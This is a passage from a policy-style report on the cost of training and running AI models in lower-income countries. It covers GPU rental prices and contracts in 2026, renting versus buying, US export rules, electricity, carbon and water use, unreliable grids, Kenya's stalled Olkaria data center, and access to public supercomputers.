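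Cluster sizes are a more recent guide to the scale. xAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). A run that filled it for 90 days would use 432 million GPU-hours, worth about $1.2 billion at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The next table shows how long the 7-billion-parameter run would take on clusters of different sizes, assuming it lost no efficiency as it spread across more GPUs. A model this small would lose efficiency on the largest clusters.

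| Cluster | GPUs | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| One rented server | 8 H100 | 10 months |
| A small rented cluster | 64 H100 | 38 days |
| E2E Networks, India | 1,024 B200 or B300 | About a day |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 2.5 hours |
| xAI's Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 18 minutes |

Air Street Press warns that its chip counts for private companies are estimates, while those for national supercomputers are exact where their operators publish them. Even a large error in the xAI figure would barely change the comparison. India's cluster is big enough to train many useful small models in a year, but Colossus 1 has about 200 times as many chips. Because India's chips are newer, the gap in speed is smaller, at about 85 times.

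### Why renting became more expensive in 2026

H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as newer chips arrived. A one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, video generation and open-weight models. Memory became much more expensive at the same time. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or dropped new clusters, which tightened supply further.

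SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also sells this data and helps clients find GPUs, so its more dramatic anecdotes deserve some caution, but its price history supports the main claim. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The composite is a separate index that combines the survey with posted prices from many clouds, as SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains.

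| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | not listed | $6.62 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | not listed |

Between October and March, the contract price rose by 38% while the composite did not change. On-demand providers usually hold their posted price steady and let the GPUs sell out, so the list price can stay the same even when none are available to rent. The composite also gives extra weight to the biggest clouds, which tend to charge more. A university that budgeted from posted prices in early 2026 would not have noticed the shortage until it tried to place an order.

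By mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers what customers of specialised GPU clouds, known as neoclouds, paid, and it gives more weight to large rentals. The median is based on 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. A small buyer without a negotiator will probably pay closer to the advertised rate. The 7-billion-parameter run would cost $162,000 at the index rate and $208,000 at the median advertised rate.

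The prices of $2.35 in March and $2.74 in October don't show a 17% rise, because one is for one-year contracts and the other is for rentals of different kinds. The safest conclusion is that prices stayed high and were still rising slightly in the autumn.

Prices for newer chips are harder to establish. The composite lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour, but the reading is undated. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for 28 November of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, but doesn't explain how it derives them. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at short notice.

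A B200 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so for training it is worth up to about 2.3 times the price. With H100s at $2.74, that limit is around $6.20. The 7-billion-parameter run would cost about $95,000 on B200s at $3.68 and about $247,000 at $9.52. Dividing each quoted price by the chip's speed shows which chip is cheaper for training, and in a shortage it is often the older one.

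### Minimum contracts

The arithmetic so far assumes that a customer can rent 64 GPUs for only 38 days. In early 2026 that was difficult. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers were sold out. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Most preferred contracts of at least a year, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

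AI companies take up much of the supply with four- or five-year contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more at a time. They also renew old H100 contracts, so those chips don't return to the market. Sellers therefore have little reason to rent a university eight servers for six weeks.

A one-year contract for 64 H100s at $2.35 an hour costs $1.32 million, and the 7-billion-parameter run would use only about a tenth of the time. The rest can go to experiments and failed runs. At the ratios above, a full project needs between 260,000 and 610,000 GPU-hours, and the contract supplies 561,000. But the team has to be ready to use the GPUs from the first day, because four months of cleaning text while the cluster sits idle would waste $440,000.

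Renting a single server is slower. Eight H100s on a one-year contract cost about $165,000, almost the same as 64 GPUs for 38 days, and could finish the run in ten months with no network between servers to fail. But a serious mistake in the sixth month can't be repaired within the contract, and the model won't be ready to use until nearly a year after training starts. A single server is a much better choice for a 1-billion-parameter model, which it can train in about a week.

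The survey's prices for contracts of three months or more are also based on the customer paying 25% in advance, which is about $41,000 for the single server. Some public bodies can't legally pay before work starts, so they need to ask about the advance payment before they compare prices.

### Renting or buying

An owner pays for the chip whether or not anyone uses it, so the useful figure is the cost per hour of actual use:

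**Cost per used hour = (installed price ÷ years of life + yearly electricity + yearly upkeep) ÷ (8,760 × occupancy)**

If an H100 costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the server and network, and lasts four years, the purchase comes to $10,000 a year. Electricity at $3,000 a year and upkeep at $2,000 bring the total to $15,000 a year. That is $2.14 per hour of use if the chip is in use 80% of the time, and $5.71 if it is in use 30% of the time.

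These inputs are only a starting point, and some published figures help to test them.

- **Price.** Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, which fits $40,000 for a chip plus its share of everything around it but doesn't confirm it. Since server prices moved so much in early 2026, only a dated quote will do.
- **Life.** Four years may be too short. Some cloud companies write off GPUs over six, and financial analysts criticised them for it until the shortage. SemiAnalysis has since seen customers renew two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price, some of them through 2028.
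- **Electricity.** The AI Index's world totals for power and chips work out at about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A chip drawing that much all year uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, so $3,000 matches a tariff of 20 cents. At 10 cents, it is half that.
- **Upkeep.** The $2,000 is 5% of the price. A supplier's maintenance quote should replace it, along with the salary of whoever will keep the machines running.
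- **Occupancy.** The scheduler's log on an existing cluster gives this. A department without a cluster should assume a low figure for the first year.

Buyers outside rich countries may also pay high interest on loans, and import duty and sales tax can add a good deal to the price. The table uses examples of 25% for duty and tax and 15% a year over four years for the loan. Its last column shows the occupancy at which owning costs the same as renting by the hour at $2.74.

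| Case | Yearly cost | At 30% | At 60% | At 80% | Break-even occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $15,000 | $5.71 | $2.85 | $2.14 | 62% |
| Six-year life | $11,700 | $4.44 | $2.22 | $1.66 | 49% |
| 25% duty and tax | $17,500 | $6.66 | $3.33 | $2.50 | 73% |
| 15% loan | $19,000 | $7.23 | $3.62 | $2.71 | 79% |
| Duty, tax and loan | $22,500 | $8.57 | $4.28 | $3.21 | 94% |

For buying chips to cost less than renting them, a university that is exempt from import duty and spending a grant needs to keep them busy a little under two-thirds of the time. A startup that pays duty and borrows from a local bank would need to keep them busy almost every hour of the year, so renting makes more sense.

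The break-even point also changes with the rental price. An owner with the starting figures could not have matched the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 even at full occupancy, but would need only 49% occupancy to match the October 2026 advertised rate of $3.53. Anyone who decided in 2025 not to buy was probably right then, but may need to redo the calculation.

So far this section has compared owning with hourly rental, which had sold out. A customer on a one-year contract pays for idle chips, as an owner does, so occupancy doesn't affect that comparison. At $2.35 an hour, the contract costs $20,600 per GPU per year, against $15,000 for owning with the starting figures and $22,500 with duty, tax and a loan. A buyer who can get neither hourly rental nor cheap credit has two expensive options that cost about the same, but the rental ends after a year.

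Owning commits the buyer for four years or more. The midpoint of the one-year rental contract price fell from about $3.00 in late 2023 to $1.70 two years later, and an institution that bought at the start of a fall like that would have seen others rent for less during most of the machine's life. Buying also requires a room with enough power and cooling, and staff who stay. If any of these is uncertain, a sensible compromise is to buy a few GPUs that fine-tuning and daily experiments will keep in use, and to rent for the rare large run.

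### Currency, payment and moving the data

Providers mostly set rents in dollars. If a university's budget is in a currency that loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the same contract costs 25% more in local money. Buying avoids most of this risk, because the buyer pays the purchase price only once, and that price makes up two-thirds of the yearly cost in the starting example. A university that rents can keep a reserve of about a quarter of the contract, or ask its funder to hold the grant in dollars.

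Even a team that has the money can have trouble paying. Cloud services that rent by the hour usually require a credit card, and a local card may have a monthly limit on foreign spending that is lower than the cost of a single day on 64 GPUs, about $4,200. Many public universities can't use a card at all. The usual alternatives are an invoice and bank transfer, a reseller that bills in local currency, or a partner or funder abroad that pays the provider directly. Each takes weeks to set up, so it's best arranged at the start of the project. The tax office may also take a share of payments to foreign suppliers. If it takes 15% and the provider insists on its full price, the cost of a GPU-hour rises from $2.74 to $3.22.

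Moving data affects the schedule more than the budget. The 8 terabytes of text for the 7-billion-parameter run would take more than a week to upload at a sustained 100 megabits a second, and more than a month at 20. Most of the text in a run of that size comes from public collections, so the team can avoid most of the wait by downloading those straight to the rented cluster and uploading only its own material, which for many languages fits on a memory stick.

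Some providers charge for data that leaves their service. At an example rate of $0.09 a gigabyte, downloading the finished model costs just over a dollar, and downloading all 8 terabytes costs about $720. Storage is still billed after the GPU rental ends, and people often forget to delete it.

### American export rules in December 2026

Nvidia's chips fall under American export law wherever they are sold, so a buyer in São Paulo or Jakarta may need permission from the US government. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips across most of the world, but in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally cancelled it on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls.

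One US export rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up somewhere else. Companies based in the United States, or with a parent company there, are exempt if the seller files reports. Amazon can therefore put H100s in a São Paulo data center without a licence, while the University of São Paulo needs one for the same chips. The rule also covers transfers inside each country, so a second-hand purchase from a local firm may need a licence too.

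The rule also restores licence requirements for countries on three US export-control lists, D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Egypt and Pakistan have long been on D:4, and Sudan and Zimbabwe on D:5.

| Who wants the chips | Licence needed? |
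|---|---|
| A university in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes |
| An American cloud company in one of those five | No, if the seller files reports |
| An institution in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country | Yes, as a rule |
| A Kenyan subsidiary of a Chinese group | Yes |
| A public university in Kenya or Bangladesh | The new rule adds no licence based on the country |

The requirement in the fourth row dates from November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, repeats that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is. A joint venture with a Chinese partner should get legal advice on who counts as its parent before ordering anything.

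Suppliers may stop deliveries even when the rule would allow them with a licence. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that their orders would not ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period ending on 19 December.

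Under a separate control, data centers outside the United States now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold, counted across linked sites, as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Centers that already serve such customers at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A new data center in Nairobi or Johor that relies on one large Chinese tenant would have to rethink its business plan, and local users might find cheaper capacity there for a while.

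Until November, renting chips remotely did not count as an export. The Bureau had taken that view in opinions from 2009 and 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exclusion but doesn't abolish it. A university in Jakarta that can't import eight H100s this winter can still legally rent them in Virginia, or from an American company's data center in Indonesia, and the rental needs no licence of its own. A company in Harare is in a weaker position because Zimbabwe is on the D:5 list. Its rental of a few dozen GPUs would be far below the threshold, but the limit applies to a data center's total supply to such customers, so a cautious provider may refuse.

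These rules change several times a year. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) changed how officials judge licence applications for some advanced chips. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took the United Arab Emirates off two restricted lists and moved it to a favoured one. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the five, and raises the possibility of further measures against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so universities in Brazil or Thailand could still ask for an exemption for small academic orders.

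Anyone buying now can use the contract to protect their budget. The order should name the chip's export classification and who applies for the licence, and promise a full refund of any deposit if the licence doesn't arrive by a fixed date. An order of 64 GPUs at $40,000 each comes to $2.56 million, and a 25% deposit on it is $640,000. It also helps to have ownership documents and a one-page description of the planned use ready, since sellers must now check who ultimately owns their customers.

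## Electricity, cooling and emissions

A rental price usually includes power and cooling. An institution that buys chips has to supply both, and it should work out how much it needs before placing the order, since a new grid connection can take longer to arrive than the servers. The formula is short:

**Electricity in kWh = GPUs × kilowatts per GPU × PUE × hours**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.80, a facility uses another 0.8 kilowatt-hours on cooling, lighting and electrical losses for every kilowatt-hour its computers use.

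### What a cluster draws

The kilowatts per GPU should cover the whole server, because processors, memory and fans draw power too. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per GPU, as Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, note. For 1,024 GPUs, the calculation goes like this:

1. Divide 1,024 by 8 to get 128 servers, and multiply by 10.2 kW. The computers need 1.31 MW.
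2. Multiply by a PUE of 1.80. The building needs 2.35 MW.
3. Multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year. The cluster uses about 20,600 MWh if it runs flat out all year.

| Cluster | Computers only | Building, PUE 1.20 | Building, PUE 1.80 | A year at PUE 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 10 kW | 12 kW | 18 kW | 161 MWh |
| 64 H100 | 82 kW | 98 kW | 147 kW | 1,290 MWh |
| 1,024 H100 | 1.31 MW | 1.57 MW | 2.35 MW | 20,600 MWh |

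Syed and colleagues use a power usage effectiveness (total facility energy divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.20 for a new hyperscale building and 1.80 for an ordinary company facility in a hot climate. They also cite International Energy Agency averages of 1.14 for hyperscalers, 1.41 worldwide and 1.92 for company facilities. A university that puts servers in a converted classroom with wall-mounted air conditioners should assume at least 1.80. It can then measure the real figure by metering the room and the servers separately for a month, preferably the hottest one.

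A high PUE also weakens the case for buying. The earlier comparison of renting and buying used an electricity cost of $3,000 a year per H100, at 20 cents per kWh. At a PUE of 1.80 and full load, that cost is about $4,000, and buying costs the same as renting at $2.74 an hour when occupancy is 67%, up from 62%.

### Carbon and water in four countries

Syed and colleagues modelled the same 1,024-GPU cluster in four countries, with a PUE of 1.80 and evaporative cooling. They estimated emissions by multiplying the building's electricity use by each national grid's average emissions per kWh, and water use by multiplying the computers' electricity use by an estimate of the litres needed per kWh.

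| Country | Grid emissions, grams of CO₂ per kWh | CO₂ a year, tonnes | Water a year, million litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 95 | 1,964 | 13.7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 468 | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| India | 670 | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| Bangladesh | 696 | 14,330 | 32.0 |

These figures are estimates for hypothetical clusters, which Syed and colleagues describe as accurate to within an order of magnitude and suited to comparing countries. The ranking by carbon emissions is reliable because Bangladesh's grid emits 7.3 times as much per kWh as Kenya's, while moving from the worst power usage effectiveness (PUE) in the model to the best cuts emissions by only a third.

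The totals are less reliable because they assume that every server draws its maximum power every hour of the year, which no real cluster does. The power estimates for the computers therefore look more like upper bounds, although Syed and colleagues call their estimates conservative lower bounds. A cluster with 60% occupancy would use a good deal less, though idle servers still draw power.

The water figures depend on the assumed litres per kWh. The results imply 3.0 for the Emirates and 1.2 for Kenya. Kenya's figure is below the 1.8 to 3.0 that Syed and colleagues cite for evaporative systems. The country's cool highlands may justify the lower figure, but a site on the hot coast at Mombasa would need more water. The model also leaves out the water that power stations use.

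Comparisons of water use often mislead because they mix days and years. Syed and colleagues repeat a claim that a 1 MW data center uses 25.5 million litres a year, enough for the daily needs of 300,000 people. That amount would last 300,000 people one day, or about 820 people a year. The Emirati cluster's 34.3 million litres would supply 940 people for a year at 100 litres each a day. A city can supply that much, but in the Emirates some of it would come from desalination, which takes more electricity.

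Immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in tanks of fluid, cuts the Emirati figure to 0.57 million litres in the model, but it costs more to install and needs technicians who can service submerged servers. A small cluster can use ordinary air conditioning, which consumes almost no water on site but takes more electricity.

Flooding can also threaten data centers. More than a fifth of Bangladesh floods in an average year, and Syed and colleagues gave a data center site in Dhaka the worst climate-risk score of the 15 sites they assessed. The country's draft AI policy for 2026 to 2030 calls for the government to buy GPUs centrally but doesn't specify where to put them.

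### The footprint of one training run

Training the 7-billion-parameter model costed earlier takes about 59,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 1.275 kW per GPU, the computers use about 75 MWh, and the whole building uses about 135 MWh at a PUE of 1.80. The run emits about 13 tonnes of CO₂ on Kenya's grid and about 94 on Bangladesh's. Evaporative cooling would use from 90,000 litres of water in Kenya to 226,000 in the Emirates.

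Throughput efficiency affects these figures as much as it affects the bill. The 59,000 GPU-hour estimate is based on 40% efficiency. At 15%, the run takes 157,000 GPU-hours, and its emissions in Bangladesh rise to about 250 tonnes. Spending a week of an engineer's time on removing a software bottleneck may cut emissions more than a new cooling system would.

Meta's published figures for Llama 2, released in 2023, provide a check on the example. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version, which is the same size as the example, on 2 trillion tokens. It reported 184,320 GPU-hours on A100s, which works out at about 41% of those chips' peak speed, so a skilled team can reach 40%. Meta counted 400 watts per GPU, or 74 MWh in total, and reported 31 tonnes of CO₂. The total is close to the example's 75 MWh only by coincidence, because Meta counted the chips alone and the example counts whole servers.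 An eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW, so Meta's run took about 150 MWh when counted the same way as the example. Cheap second-hand A100s therefore use about twice as much electricity as H100s for the same training.

The energy use and emissions from training BLOOM are unusually well documented. An international group of researchers trained the 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues estimated that training used 433 MWh of electricity, which emitted only about 25 tonnes because France's grid is mostly nuclear. Including idle equipment and hardware manufacturing raised the total to about 50 tonnes. Manufacturing accounted for about 11 tonnes, which could not be measured by metering electricity at the site. On a more carbon-intensive grid, manufacturing would make up a much smaller share of the total because the electricity would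 emit far more.

Published figures also tend to cover only the final run. If total research compute is 4.4 to 10.4 times that of the final run, as Denain and Wu found for three companies, the whole project in Bangladesh would emit roughly 410 to 980 tonnes.

Syed and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning with LoRA on eight GPUs for a week uses 1.7 MWh, and that pretraining a frontier model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days takes about 40,000 times as much energy. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary pretraining, but the fine-tuned model still depends on energy that someone else has already used for pretraining.

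### Years of answering questions

An H100 in a busy server takes about 20 MWh a year at a PUE of 1.80, so seven of them answering questions for a year use slightly more electricity than the 135 MWh training run. Over three years, two or three H100s use about as much as the training run. Training will therefore account for most of a model's footprint only if few people use the model.

Sharing a GPU among many users takes much less electricity per token. An H100 serving many users at a combined 1,500 tokens a second uses about 0.4 kWh per million tokens, including cooling. At that rate, the helpline described earlier would need about 130 kWh a month for its 300 million tokens. If the helpline had its own GPU, the chip would be idle more than 90% of the time and still draw power.

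The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). But generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. A clinic that moves from a chatbot to an agent that reads whole patient files would need to recalculate both its electricity use and its API bill.

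### World demand to 2030

The IEA's April projections put the electricity use of all data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Total use grew by 17% in 2025. Use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. A year earlier, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* had a base case of 945 TWh for 2030, so the forecast has barely changed despite a surge in investment. The agency says shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are holding back faster growth. It published newer scenarios in its annual outlook on 19 November 2026, including *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), and planners should check the April figures against them.

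Three percent of the world's electricity is a modest share, but data center demand is concentrated in a few places. According to the IEA, data centers may account for as much as a fifth of the growth in Malaysia's electricity demand to 2030. Syed and colleagues cite an IEA figure that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive under 4% of new data center capacity.

The AI data center boom will affect most poorer countries mainly through the market for power equipment, where a utility in Lusaka buys from some of the same factories as a data center developer in Texas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects demand from AI data centers to strain the supply of transformers.

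### When the grid is unreliable

A sudden power cut, like a hardware fault, costs a training run everything since its last save, or checkpoint. Frequent saves limit the loss, but each one takes time. Supercomputer operators have long used a simple rule to balance the two:

**Time between saves ≈ √(2 × time one save takes × average time between failures)**

If saving a checkpoint takes two minutes and the power fails without warning once a day, the team should save about every 75 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take about 5% of the run, not counting restarts. With one failure every ten days, saving every four hours is enough. The software should keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, because a power cut during a save can corrupt the file.

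Planned cuts are easier to handle. In November 2025, Kenya's president, William Ruto, said the country was cutting power in rotation between 5 pm and 10 pm every day. If a 64-GPU cluster lost power for those five hours every night, the 38-day run would take about 50 days, provided the team stopped and restarted it each time. An owner who must use the chips for about 62% of all hours to match the price of renting would have to use them for almost 80% of the hours with power.

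Backup power avoids the delay but costs money. The 64-GPU cluster needs about 730 kWh to run for five hours. All prices here are examples.

- **Diesel.** A generator that gets 3.5 kWh from a litre costing $1.20 produces power at 34 cents per kWh in fuel alone, against a grid tariff of 20 cents. Fuel for 38 nights costs about $9,600.
- **A five-hour battery.** At $300 per kWh installed, it costs about $220,000, more than renting GPUs for the whole run.
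- **A 15-minute battery.** It costs about $11,000 and gives the software time to save and shut down cleanly. For most small clusters this is the best first purchase.

The generator has to power the cooling as well as the servers, or the room will overheat within minutes. It also has to handle sudden changes in load. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centers repeatedly swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second. A generator or a weak rural line may not keep up, and the servers may restart, which the team may blame on the GPUs. Comparing the restart times with a voltage log usually shows whether the power supply is the cause.

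Diesel can reduce the advantage of a clean grid. Burning a litre releases about 2.7 kg of CO₂, so the generator described above emits roughly 770 grams per kWh. If diesel covers five hours of every 24 in Kenya, the training run's emissions rise from 13 tonnes to about 32. In Bangladesh, whose grid is nearly as dirty as the generator, they rise only from 94 tonnes to about 96.

Syed and colleagues suggest a quick estimate for small projects, which takes a diesel generator's emissions to be two to three times those of the local grid. This method underestimates emissions where the grid is clean. For Kenya, it gives 190 to 290 grams per kWh, well under half of what the fuel releases. Multiplying the litres of diesel burned by 2.7 gives a safer estimate, in kilograms of CO2.

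### Why Kenya's geothermal data center stalled

Kenya has one of the cleanest grids in the world, which made it a natural place to test whether clean power could attract large AI data centers. During President William Ruto's state visit to Washington in May 2024, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data center at Olkaria, about 100 km northwest of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power and host Microsoft's cloud services for East Africa. The companies aimed to open it by May 2026, but construction had not started by then, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

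Ruto blamed a lack of electricity for the stalled $1 billion Microsoft data center project in Kenya. In November 2025, he told Kenyans in Doha that one data center needed 1,000 MW while the whole country had 2,300 MW (Kimani, 2026, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*). In the spring of 2026, he told local leaders in Nairobi that the project would need a third of the country's installed capacity of about 3,000 MW, and that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country".

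That explanation fits the plan's final size better than its first stage. The campus was to start at roughly 100 MW and grow to 1,000 MW over the long term, according to *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026). The first stage, equal to about 3% of Kenya's installed capacity, would not black out half the country, but it would be a heavy constant load on a grid that is short of power every evening.

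Money probably mattered at least as much. Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it couldn't give guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted, according to people familiar with the negotiations quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Officials also told Semafor that the Treasury had not approved the project. Under such a guarantee, Kenya would have carried the risk of idle capacity, as if it had bought the machines itself.

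Ruto had reasons to stress the power shortage. He was using the project to argue for raising $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, and he faces an election in 2027.

The project's status is still disputed. In May, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, denied that the government had suspended it, and John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, said talks were continuing. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. In September, the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. In July, Syed and colleagues listed it as under development and used Kenya as their example of low-carbon AI. Their calculations about the grid still hold, but the data center has not been built.

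Two alternatives have come up since. A local developer, EcoCloud, is discussing a 60 MW site. In August, the Greek company Amaco Energy Group proposed a $1.5 billion data center in Mombasa that would not use the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It would run on liquefied natural gas (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*). Gas plants typically emit 400 to 500 grams of CO₂ per kWh, four to five times Kenya's grid average, so the project would give up the low-carbon electricity that made Kenya attractive. The IEA also estimates that, to stay reliable, data centers running on their own gas plants must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand requires.

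None of this stops a Kenyan university from running its own GPUs. A 1,024-GPU cluster needs 2.35 MW, less than a fortieth as much as Olkaria's first stage, and a 64-GPU cluster needs about as much as a large supermarket. Experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the Kenyan case.

### Computing abroad on a cleaner grid

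The carbon argument for training abroad is strong. Syed and colleagues calculate that their 1,024-GPU cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes a year in Bangladesh but 412 in Sweden, where hydropower and nuclear plants supply most of the electricity. Both figures assume a PUE of 1.80. At the hyperscale average of 1.14, the Swedish figure would be about 260 tonnes.

The real saving is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Sweden exports electricity, so a new data center there can leave less clean power for its neighbours, which may burn more gas or coal. The climate effect depends on which power station runs harder when the new load arrives. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) also reviews research which found that moving computing to cleaner regions saves much less in practice than in theory, because of network delays, limited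 capacity and regulation.

Those obstacles affect some work more than others. Training doesn't require quick responses, and a team can usually download most of its text to a foreign cluster, so pretraining is the easiest work to move. A service that answers patients in Dakar is much harder to move. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, note that GPUs rented in Europe can be slow to reach from West Africa because of bottlenecks in undersea cables, and cost several times more relative to local incomes.

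They would also like data centers to be built in places in the Global South that have renewable power. A Bangladeshi team that trained its model in Kenya would cut its emissions by about 86%, but at present it would struggle to find GPUs to rent there. South Africa is the only African country with AI chips in a public cloud in the Oxford researchers' later census, but it is also on Syed and colleagues' list of 16 countries with both high water stress and a carbon-heavy grid.

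The main reasons for computing at home are control over data and access, as the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. Jobs are a weaker reason. An American development agency's $300 million investment in African data centers created 31.3 MW of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs, according to Syed and colleagues. In a country that rations power, a cluster also competes with other users for electricity. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs can use 20,600 MWh in a year, enough to supply about 20,000 households at 1,000 kWh each.

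Carbon emissions will rarely determine where a team does a single run. Moving the example run from Bangladesh to Sweden saves up to 92 tonnes, worth about $9,200 at an example price of $100 a tonne, while the GPUs cost $162,000 to rent. But a team can usually choose where it rents, so it can ask each provider for the grid's emissions and the site's PUE and pick the cleaner of two similar offers. Some shared public supercomputers also run on clean power.

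It makes sense for most institutions on a dirty or unreliable grid to pretrain models abroad and to fine-tune and serve them at home. Fine-tuning on eight GPUs for a week emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide even on India's or Bangladesh's grid, which is too little to justify sending patients' records to another country.

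## Getting time on a shared supercomputer

A team that pretrains its model abroad can sometimes use GPUs for free. Many governments own supercomputers and give time on them to researchers, and increasingly to companies, whose projects pass a review. A supercomputer is a large group of servers with fast links between them, which pretraining needs. The European Union has committed roughly €7 billion to its joint supercomputing programme for 2021 to 2027, according to Bianchini and colleagues.

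Users of a shared supercomputer submit jobs to a queue. Each job starts when enough chips are available and stops after a fixed number of hours, so a ministry could train a farming assistant on the machine but would have to host it somewhere else. Free allocations also expire, and most schemes accept applications from only some countries.

### Who can apply

Eligibility usually depends on where the applicant's institution is. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the European programme, lists 44 countries and territories whose institutions can use its share of the machines it acquired before 2020. Eleven are middle-income: Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Tunisia is the only African country on the list, which includes no countries from Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia. Newer machines can have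 different lists, so applicants should check the documents for each call.

The United States runs two national schemes. ACCESS gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on machines at several universities, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) does something similar for AI projects. Both call for a project leader at an American institution, though foreign collaborators can join an ACCESS project. When ACCESS opened in 2022, the lowest of its four tiers offered 400,000 credits for a short project description, while the highest had no credit limit but required a full proposal, with reviews twice a year. Exchange rates vary by machine, so applicants have to convert credits into GPU-hours to see how much computing time they would get.

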